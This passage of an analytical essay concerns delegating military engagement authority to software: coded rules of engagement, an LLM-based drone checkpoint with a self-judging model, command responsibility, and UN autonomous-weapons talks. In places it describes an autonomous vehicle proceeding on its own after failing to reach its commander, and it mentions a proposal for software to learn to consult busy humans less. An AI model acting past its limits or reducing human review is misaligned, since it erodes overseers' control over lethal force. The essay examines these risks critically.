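- The interception would take place inside a preset area and a set distance, such as 300 miles, from any foreign territory except the enemy's.
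- The chance of success is at least 80 per cent.
- Someone has updated the stored information within the last ten days.
- No higher echelon has overridden the system.

Software can check all of these, but the numbers suit some situations much better than others. A 300-mile margin may be reasonable over the Pacific, but a battery near Tallinn could never meet it because Finland is about 50 miles away. The 80 per cent threshold saves interceptors for better shots, but it would forbid a 70 per cent shot at a missile about to hit a city. Sanders writes that a defence that stops 99 per cent of missiles still counts as a failure. An officer would see that the threshold no longer served its purpose and ask for permission to ignore it.

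Under the last condition, no reply counts as consent, so the system would fire even if the Secretary of Defense wanted to stop the shot but couldn't because communications were down.

The conditions also have to be applied together. One sample rule in the thesis has the action "Shoot" and a single condition, that three sources provide data. Taken literally, it would have the system fire at anything three sensors detected. Sanders plainly means the rules to limit the system jointly, but he leaves the question of how to resolve conflicts between them to future work.

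The system's results depend on its stored facts as much as on its rules. In one of his examples, the system finds no weapon able to respond unless someone edits its data to record that a submarine's missiles have the necessary range. A person who maintains the data can therefore change the result without changing the rules.

Sanders acknowledges that automation can make a system less flexible if every change means rewriting code. He proposes keeping the rules in separate files that a user or maintainer can edit with the regional command's approval. The thesis describes a design for the unit, which he didn't build or test.

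### One setting that affects every engagement

A commander could also adjust many rules at once with a single setting. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) describes a simulated air defence with a "conflict level" from 0 (peace) to 1 (full-scale war), which users set according to their own assessment of the situation.

The software rates each aircraft as a low, medium or high threat from its range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, type and likely intent. The conflict level affects which intent the software considers likely, such as scouting or attacking. The software then assigns weapons to targets without human intervention. The six factors allow 1,215 rules. Das wrote a small number of them and let the software fill in the rest, so in many situations it would apply a rule that no person had written.

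A low, fast approach is much more likely to be an attack when many of the aircraft nearby are hostile, as with missile labels in a heavy raid compared with a quiet day. Das uses fuzzy logic, in which something can belong partly to several categories, instead of probabilities, but users can make a similar adjustment through the conflict level. A change in the conflict level can therefore change an aircraft's rating even if the aircraft has done nothing different.

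Only someone with the authority to change the rules of engagement should set the conflict level. An area air defence commander already sets the weapons control status and could set the conflict level too. An operator who could raise it from 0.2 to 0.8 after an alarming radio message would loosen the rules for every aircraft on the screen.

Das reports that the weapon assignment worked well with up to 30 weapons against 90 targets and that users found the reasoning logical. In 500 runs, the part of the software that responds to radar jamming never pursued two conflicting goals. None of this measures how often the system would shoot at a harmless aircraft. Das also seems to apply one statistical test backwards. He says he will reject a result above the critical value, which is 0.14, but accepts one of 0.66. He leaves rules such as visual identification to later work.

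In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff describe a US Army War College design that lets a commander adjust how many steps people must check. The inputs are the AI's confidence in a target and the commander's tolerance of risk, each from 0 to 100. The design resembles Hart's command rheostat, which adjusts who may approve the strike.

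In the worked example, risk tolerance is 33, halfway between "low" and "moderate", and confidence is 66, halfway between "moderate" and "high". One rule applies to each of the four combinations, with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule recommends a level of human involvement, scored as 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. A weighted average of these scores below 0.25 means minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 means maximum.

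Suppose the four rules recommend moderate, minimum, maximum and moderate involvement:

0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5, so involvement is moderate.

The commander now raises the risk tolerance to 66. Four rules again apply, and suppose that one recommends moderate involvement and three recommend minimum:

0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0.125, so involvement is minimum.

Fewer people will check the same evidence about the target. At the maximum level, a person verifies every step. At the minimum level, software finds the target, picks a weapon and estimates the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and a person reviews only the finished proposal. At the moderate level, a person also inspects any step where the confidence or risk estimate misses a strict threshold. A person gives the final authorisation at every level.

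The design depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Lowrance and colleagues warn that software trained on exposed vehicles in summer is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden ones in winter. If its confidence is high when it makes those mistakes, they will get the least scrutiny.

The three researchers leave experiments to future work. They also suggest that software could eventually learn how much human involvement to require by tracking whether people corrected its past decisions. If staff were too busy to correct much, the software could learn to consult them less.

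### Giving the rules to a language model

A language model can take rules in ordinary English, which seems to avoid the programmer's problem. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests this at a simulated four-gate military checkpoint guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots.

They wrote thirty rules, ten of which are rules of engagement. Some of those ten are fairly easy to check, such as the ban on pursuing people beyond the perimeter without authorisation. Others need judgement. For example, the robots may not use lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and must fall back on defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous.

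When an order or alert arrives, the software picks the three rules whose wording best matches it. A language model receives these rules, along with the position and status of each machine, and returns a list of commands. A "judge" then checks the commands against the rules. The judge is the same model with different instructions, so it may well make the same errors.

The researchers gave ten orders and alerts to each of four small models running on a desktop computer. The table shows the share of missions the judge considered successful.

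| Type of mission | Gemma | LLaMA | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine orders | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Unknown vehicle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Recovery after a problem | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Several events at once | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Order that breaks a rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Gemma also scored 100 per cent under a stricter standard that required exact compliance with every rule, while LLaMA scored 70 per cent, down from 80 per cent overall. Missions took 4.2 to 6.8 seconds on average, which is quick enough for a checkpoint.

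The sample is small. If the researchers scored each mission once, the percentages are possible only if a single order tested the last row. That order was to send everything to the east gate, although the rules require at least one machine at each gate. None of the ten inputs asked for the use of a weapon, so the results provide little evidence about the rules on lethal force.

The way the software selects rules is a bigger weakness. In the researchers' example, when an unknown vehicle approaches, the software picks a procedure for inspections, a rule about checking identity and a rule about restricted zones. It leaves out the limit on lethal force and the rule that, if the robots suspect non-combatants are present, they may only observe and report. The software might also fail to retrieve that second rule after an alert about "children near the west gate", because the rule doesn't contain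 the word "children".

A rule's wording can also change between the full list and what the model receives. In the full list, the rule about restricted zones forbids entering them unless there is a verified threat. In a simplified example of the model's input, the same rule requires protecting the access points to those zones, which gives the robots something to defend instead of limiting where they may go.

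### Deciding beforehand

These systems would all apply rules during an engagement. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) is more about the thinking people do beforehand. S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, adapts the advance care directive from medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. In an "advance control directive", commanders would decide which actions an autonomous system may take in future situations, while they have time to think and experts to consult.

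She sees a need for this where people can't follow events as they happen. A defence against cyberattacks may react too fast, an underwater drone may cross the ocean too slowly to hold anyone's attention, and a swarm may involve too many machines at once. In simulation, officers could slow down a two-second engagement and examine each choice, or watch the main events of a month-long voyage in an afternoon. They would also train with the real system before they signed anything.

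Devitt proposes a method but sets no particular legal or operational limits. She leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for it, and accepts that a directive may not explain unexpected behaviour. The medical comparison also has a weak point, because a commander's directive affects other people, who haven't agreed to it, and software has to apply it. Patients decide about their own bodies, and a doctor at the bedside interprets what they wrote.

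*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command. The commander states the purpose, sets limits and says when the machine must report back. The machine works out how to do the task and could pass parts of it to other machines.

They illustrate this with a fictional evacuation. A driverless vehicle must take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital under enemy threat. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the one partly hidden by trees. She tells it to put concealment before speed, to report if the risk of detection rises, and to notify her with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey.

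Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this afterwards.

The story is meant to show good initiative, but it also shows that the order was incomplete. By asking for a recommendation, the commander implied that she would make the decision, but she did not say what to do if the connection was lost. Carrying on is a sensible default for an ambulance, whereas a munition whose target has moved just outside the permitted area should default to not attacking.

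An earlier assessment answered "yes and no" to whether machines can follow a commander's intent. Partly because of this story, Hepworth and colleagues change that answer to "yes". But the vehicle in the story succeeds because they wrote it that way, so a trial with a real vehicle and a jammed radio would be much better evidence.

### When the rules change, or allies have different ones

Rules of engagement can change while a mission is under way. Suppose a headquarters declares a village off limits at 10:10 and sends the update to 40 units, each of which has a 95 per cent chance of receiving it within ten minutes. On average, two units will still be using the old rules at 10:20. The chance that all 40 have the new ones is 0.95^40, or 13 per cent.

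A commander can limit the damage by giving each permission an expiry time, so a unit that hears nothing must eventually stop. Fifteen minutes might suit a munition searching near a village. Sanders allows ten days for stored information and suggests one or two days for busy areas, but ten days would be far too long for that munition. Expiry is riskier in air defence, because a battery whose permission runs out during a raid leaves a town unprotected. It may be safer to let that battery keep its last orders, as the US Army does with crews that lose contact.

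Coalition members may have different but equally valid rules, and none of the four technical designs deals with this. Suppose country A allows strikes at 90 per cent confidence or above with up to three expected civilian casualties, while country B requires at least 95 per cent and no expected civilian casualties. If their shared system finds a rocket launcher with 92 per cent confidence and one expected civilian casualty, the strike is allowed under country A's rules but not under country B's.

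If the system applies the strictest rule of any member, nobody is allowed to attack, and A's troops could come under fire because of B's policy. If it applies each country's rules to that country's own weapons, only A can attack. This is close to NATO's practice, in which a national official can refuse the use of that country's aircraft. But if B's drone found the launcher, B has helped with a strike that its own rules forbid. B could attach conditions to its drone's data, but then A's troops might never hear about the launcher.

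The countries would also have to agree on shared definitions or give the program a separate set for each country. NATO members, for example, don't fully agree on how self-defence relates to the law of armed conflict. Governments also keep their thresholds secret, and an ally could work out many of them by watching which targets the software withholds from which users.

### Consistency and interpretation

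The best argument for coded limits is that they don't vary with the person applying them. Lowrance and colleagues point out that AI doesn't tire or lose its judgement under the stress of combat, as a team of analysts might. Software applies a 500-metre limit the same way at any hour, and it can log every attack it blocks.

Coded rules also reach each unit in the same form, which would have prevented a change that occurred on 11 September 2001. As the condition for shooting down an airliner passed from the White House to the air-defence sector, it changed from a verified hijacking to a failure to respond.

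But software would apply a bad condition just as consistently. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 relied on software criteria that were too broad, and every battery with the same criteria could have made the same mistake. When soldiers interpret a vague rule themselves, some get it wrong, but when a programmer interprets it for them, they all get the programmer's reading, even in situations the programmer never imagined. For example, a program that counts night digging as hostile intent would flag every farmer who digs beside a road at night, even where a soldier might remember that the village irrigates its fields after dark.

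Commanders could reduce this danger by allowing coded rules to block an attack or refer it to a person, but never to authorise one. A misreading would then usually cause a delay or a missed target. In missile defence, however, a rule that wrongly blocks a shot lets the missile through, which could destroy a city.

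## Who is responsible for an engagement after authority is delegated?

Suppose a programmer defines "hostile intent" too broadly, a major approves the software, a captain launches a munition that uses it, and the munition kills a farmer digging beside a road at night. All three helped cause his death, but none decided to kill a farmer. A superior who delegates engagement authority passes the power to decide down the chain of command but keeps some of the responsibility. How much depends on what each person had a duty to do and what they knew.

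### Duties before an attack

Those who plan or decide on an attack have the main duties. They must distinguish military objectives from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, take feasible precautions, and assess the available information in good faith.

Ezekannagha's article for the Lieber Institute lists precautions from the Pentagon's law of war manual. Staff can check how reliable the intelligence is, compare the location with no-strike lists, observe the target directly, and confirm just before firing that it is the intended one. They can also re-examine approved targets at reasonable intervals to see whether the enemy still uses them. If staff had done this last check properly, they would probably have found the school in Minab.

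A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information, so a strike that kills civilians can be lawful. Conversely, a captain who has a drone and an hour to spare but shells a house without trying to learn who lives there breaks the rule on precautions, even if only enemy soldiers turn out to be inside.

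The person who approves a strike must make these judgements about that target. The superior who delegated the authority must give lawful instructions, make sure subordinates know the rules, and act when subordinates break them. The state must review new weapons, investigate suspected violations and punish crimes. It is also responsible for what its armed forces do, so it can owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if no individual committed a crime.

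Armed forces can also discipline people without proving a crime, as the US Navy did when it removed the captain of the Gettysburg from command.

### What a superior must have known

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for it. Command responsibility deals with superiors who fail to stop or punish crimes that their subordinates commit. In general, a prosecutor has to prove four things:

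1. The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
2. Those people committed a war crime or were about to commit one.
3. The superior knew this or had reason to know it.
4. The superior didn't take the reasonable steps available to prevent the crime or have it punished.

Treaties define the third requirement differently. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires only that superiors had information that should have led them to the right conclusion. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires only that a military commander "should have known".

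A colonel who leaves reports of unlawful strikes unread in her inbox could be responsible under either standard. If she never asked for reports and nobody sent any, she might escape responsibility under the first standard but not the second. The United States has joined neither treaty, but The Cove treats the Protocol's rules on command responsibility as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the Protocol.

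### The superior who raised the threshold

Suppose subordinates could approve strikes with up to three expected civilian deaths, and a general raises that limit to ten. The order isn't a crime in itself. Like the old American cut-off value, the limit determines who may approve a strike, and the subordinate must still judge whether the harm would be excessive. Ten deaths might be excessive for killing one lorry driver but not for stopping a missile attack on a city.

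The general's position changes as reports come in. Suppose subordinates approve all 60 strikes with estimates between four and ten, and record only "within limit" as the reason in each file. The general then has grounds to suspect that they have stopped weighing harm against military advantage. If some of the strikes were war crimes and the general does nothing, a prosecutor could argue that the general bears command responsibility. If the general told subordinates that any strike below ten was automatically lawful, that instruction was wrong and the general's responsibility is more direct.

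Such a case would still be difficult to win, because the prosecutor must first show that a subordinate committed a crime. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, that means proving that the subordinate knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

The general may also receive very few reports. Ezekannagha notes that the law of war imposes no general duty to assess the damage after every attack. Under the narrower standard, a general who gets no assessments can be held responsible for less, and so benefits from not knowing. Cutting the teams that study civilian harm, as the Pentagon has done, can therefore make superiors harder to hold responsible, even if nobody intended that.

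### The officer who could not check

The Cove presents a scenario in which an Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2.47 a.m. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have studied the target for sixteen hours. The software shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice.

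The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, puts one question to the ally's staff, and approves the strike, which goes as planned. The article objects that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for this situation, so the commander had to invent a procedure and was lucky that it worked.

The confidence score doesn't determine whether the strike was lawful. Even if the 94 per cent score is accurate, six in every hundred recommendations with that score are wrong. The target was one of seven on a list. If all seven had the same score and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 35 per cent (1 − 0.94^7).

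Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the Minab investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. The same question applies here. The answer depends partly on how the model had performed before, whether anyone had warned the commander about it, and how urgent the target was. A commander may have only ninety seconds if a launcher is about to fire, but deciding that quickly is hard to justify for a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow.

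A commander who honestly believed a target was military would be unlikely to be convicted of a crime if it turned out to be a family home. The crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An officer who approves every recommendation without looking comes closer to recklessness. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation's view that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little or no judgement over the use of force.

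An investigator should also ask who allowed only 90 seconds. If a superior gave the officer neither the means nor the time to check, the superior made the more important mistake. The officer could still have refused, and The Cove reminds its readers that they "can say no".

### The commander who launched a searching munition

A commander who launches a munition that selects its own target is responsible as the person who decided on the attack. Command responsibility doesn't cover the munition's choice of target, because a munition isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

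The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that users can often anticipate these effects. It warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

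In the earlier example of one military vehicle among 99 civilian ones, 85 per cent of the targets that the munition accepted were civilian. The commander's responsibility for launching it there depends on what they knew:

- If they knew the error rates and the traffic, they knew that the munition would probably hit civilians. The launch would be indiscriminate, and a court could convict them.
- If they had heard only that the seeker was "95 per cent accurate" and didn't send an available drone to look at the road, they failed to take a feasible precaution. A crime would be harder to prove.
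- If the road was empty in every picture and refugees arrived ten minutes after the launch, the commander may have done nothing wrong.

After the first mistake, the commander's superior may also be responsible. Once a report of dead refugees reaches headquarters, a general who permits the same kind of launch the next day can no longer claim to be unaware of the danger.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

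Some philosophers and campaigners argue that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap". In their view, people can fairly be held responsible for a death only if they could foresee and control its cause. By that standard nobody is responsible, because the programmer couldn't foresee this road, the commander couldn't predict which vehicle the munition would choose, and the munition can't be guilty of anything. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) concludes that real accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons.

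The usual reply is that the commander who deploys the weapon remains responsible. Artillery officers can't predict where each fragment will land either, but they are still responsible for firing the gun. Governments generally accept this principle. The UN experts' draft states that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and the Pentagon official who spoke to Lyngaas took the same view of AI tools.

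This reply shows that somebody must explain the attack, but that person may not deserve punishment. The commander whose munition killed the unexpected refugees can fully explain the attack and still be blameless, as can a gunner whose shell had a faulty fuse.

A more serious gap appears when many people each make a small mistake. Several people could have corrected the outdated entry for the school in Minab, but perhaps none of them knew enough to have committed a crime. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't close this gap, because people had selected the building that the missiles hit.

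Holding the last person in the chain responsible can also be unfair. In the earlier example of a major who changes a software limit that affects fifty fire missions, the lieutenant who approves the missions has the least chance of noticing a problem. Ezekannagha recommends naming people at each echelon who must manage the system and monitor its updates, so that the job doesn't fall to contractors by default. An investigator could then ask whether the major did that job properly, without having to prove that anyone foresaw a particular death.

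### How much human involvement is enough?

Governments describe the human role in similar phrases that commit them to different things.

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", opposed to a binding treaty |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Red Cross | No autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on all others |
| States seeking a treaty | Binding rules, with "meaningful human control" in many proposals |
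| Russia | Human control, but each state chooses its form |
| Turkey | No need for constant, direct control, and no treaty |
| Officers such as Hart | Some engagements with no human directly involved, if the system proves reliable |

Firlej and Taeihagh explain that American officials prefer the term "judgment" to "control" because "control" might imply that a weapon needs constant human input. According to The Cove, 42 states, not including Australia, called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

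The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the most specific position. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they wouldn't risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that armed groups could acquire such weapons and that police might use them, although human rights law permits deadly force only as a last resort.

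The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus can become a military objective through its use, such as carrying soldiers, but it may be carrying children by the time the munition hits it.

A munition that searches open country for tanks for fifteen minutes might satisfy most of these positions, including the ICRC's, if people had set suitable limits. Hart's case for automation is also strongest for enemy artillery and missile systems, which are military by nature. The positions differ much more on a munition that searches for people. The ICRC would prohibit it everywhere, while the American and British wording leaves its use open to argument.

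### The UN talks

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus. An expert group spent three years drafting the elements of a possible agreement and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

The report defines autonomous weapons partly by who chooses the target. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attack's planners have identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets from a class falls within the definition. If American policy followed this reading, "all tanks in this valley" wouldn't count as a specific group, and a munition searching for them would need senior review.

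Other parts of the text became weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames states including Russia and the United States. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Losing traceability matters for responsibility because investigators need to reconstruct how a system selected its target.

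The member states met again in November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Some formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

In the early hours of 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. Experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty and urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a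 General Assembly committee in October.

Any member state can still block a treaty under the convention. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Separate talks would let willing states move faster, but probably without several of the countries that make the most weapons.

### May a supplier limit how armed forces use its product?

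Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons raised the question of whether a company can reserve some decisions about the use of force. The Cove reports that the government terminated the company's federal contract on 27 February 2026, a California federal court issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay on 8 April.

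The argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know where their products fail and can choose what to sell. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable to select targets has good reason to refuse that use. The argument against is that governments and commanders answer for a war, and a company that could veto a lawful attack would hold some of their authority without the same responsibility.

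The effect of a supplier's limit on the use of its software depends on when the limit applies. If the contract rules out a use from the start, commanders can plan around it or buy from someone else, much as NATO plans around an ally's refusal to let its aircraft bomb certain targets. If the company could switch off the software halfway through an air raid, the limit would work more like a hidden level of approval. In either case, commanders keep their duties, because a strike that complies with the contract can still be unlawful.

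### Records for an investigator

An investigator would need evidence other than memory to establish each person's part in an engagement. The 9/11 Commission's staff had only people's memories as evidence of the president's first approval to shoot down airliners.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Who held authority? | The order delegating it, its expiry time, and the names of those who approved the strike or could have stopped it |
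| Which rules applied? | The rules of engagement, casualty limit and software settings at that minute, and who had last changed them |
| What did the system show? | The approver's screen, including the confidence score, the age of the intelligence and any warnings |
| How long did the review last? | When the approver opened the file, which evidence they viewed, and when they decided |

The Cove suggests creating part of this record during the engagement. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each before approving. A second officer would also have to agree if the risk to civilians was above a certain level. The unit would keep a record of each AI-assisted strike, and higher headquarters would look for patterns across units.

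The name of the model matters because a supplier may update the model between strikes. The Cove proposes considering a new legal review after each update. Investigators may also need to rerun the old version with the same data, so a contract should require someone to keep a copy. Turkey told the UN experts that their report should not require states to share source code or training data. That limit could make such a test difficult for outsiders.

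Review time alone is an unreliable measure of how carefully an officer checked a proposal. A file may stay open for four minutes without anyone studying it, and an experienced officer may need only one minute to reject an obvious decoy. Investigators can learn more from the pattern of decisions. Suppose 5 per cent of the software's proposals are wrong and an officer has approved 200 in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 were right is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,000, so the officer almost certainly approved at least one wrong proposal. To find such patterns, investigators need records of the strikes that officers refused as well as the ones they approved.
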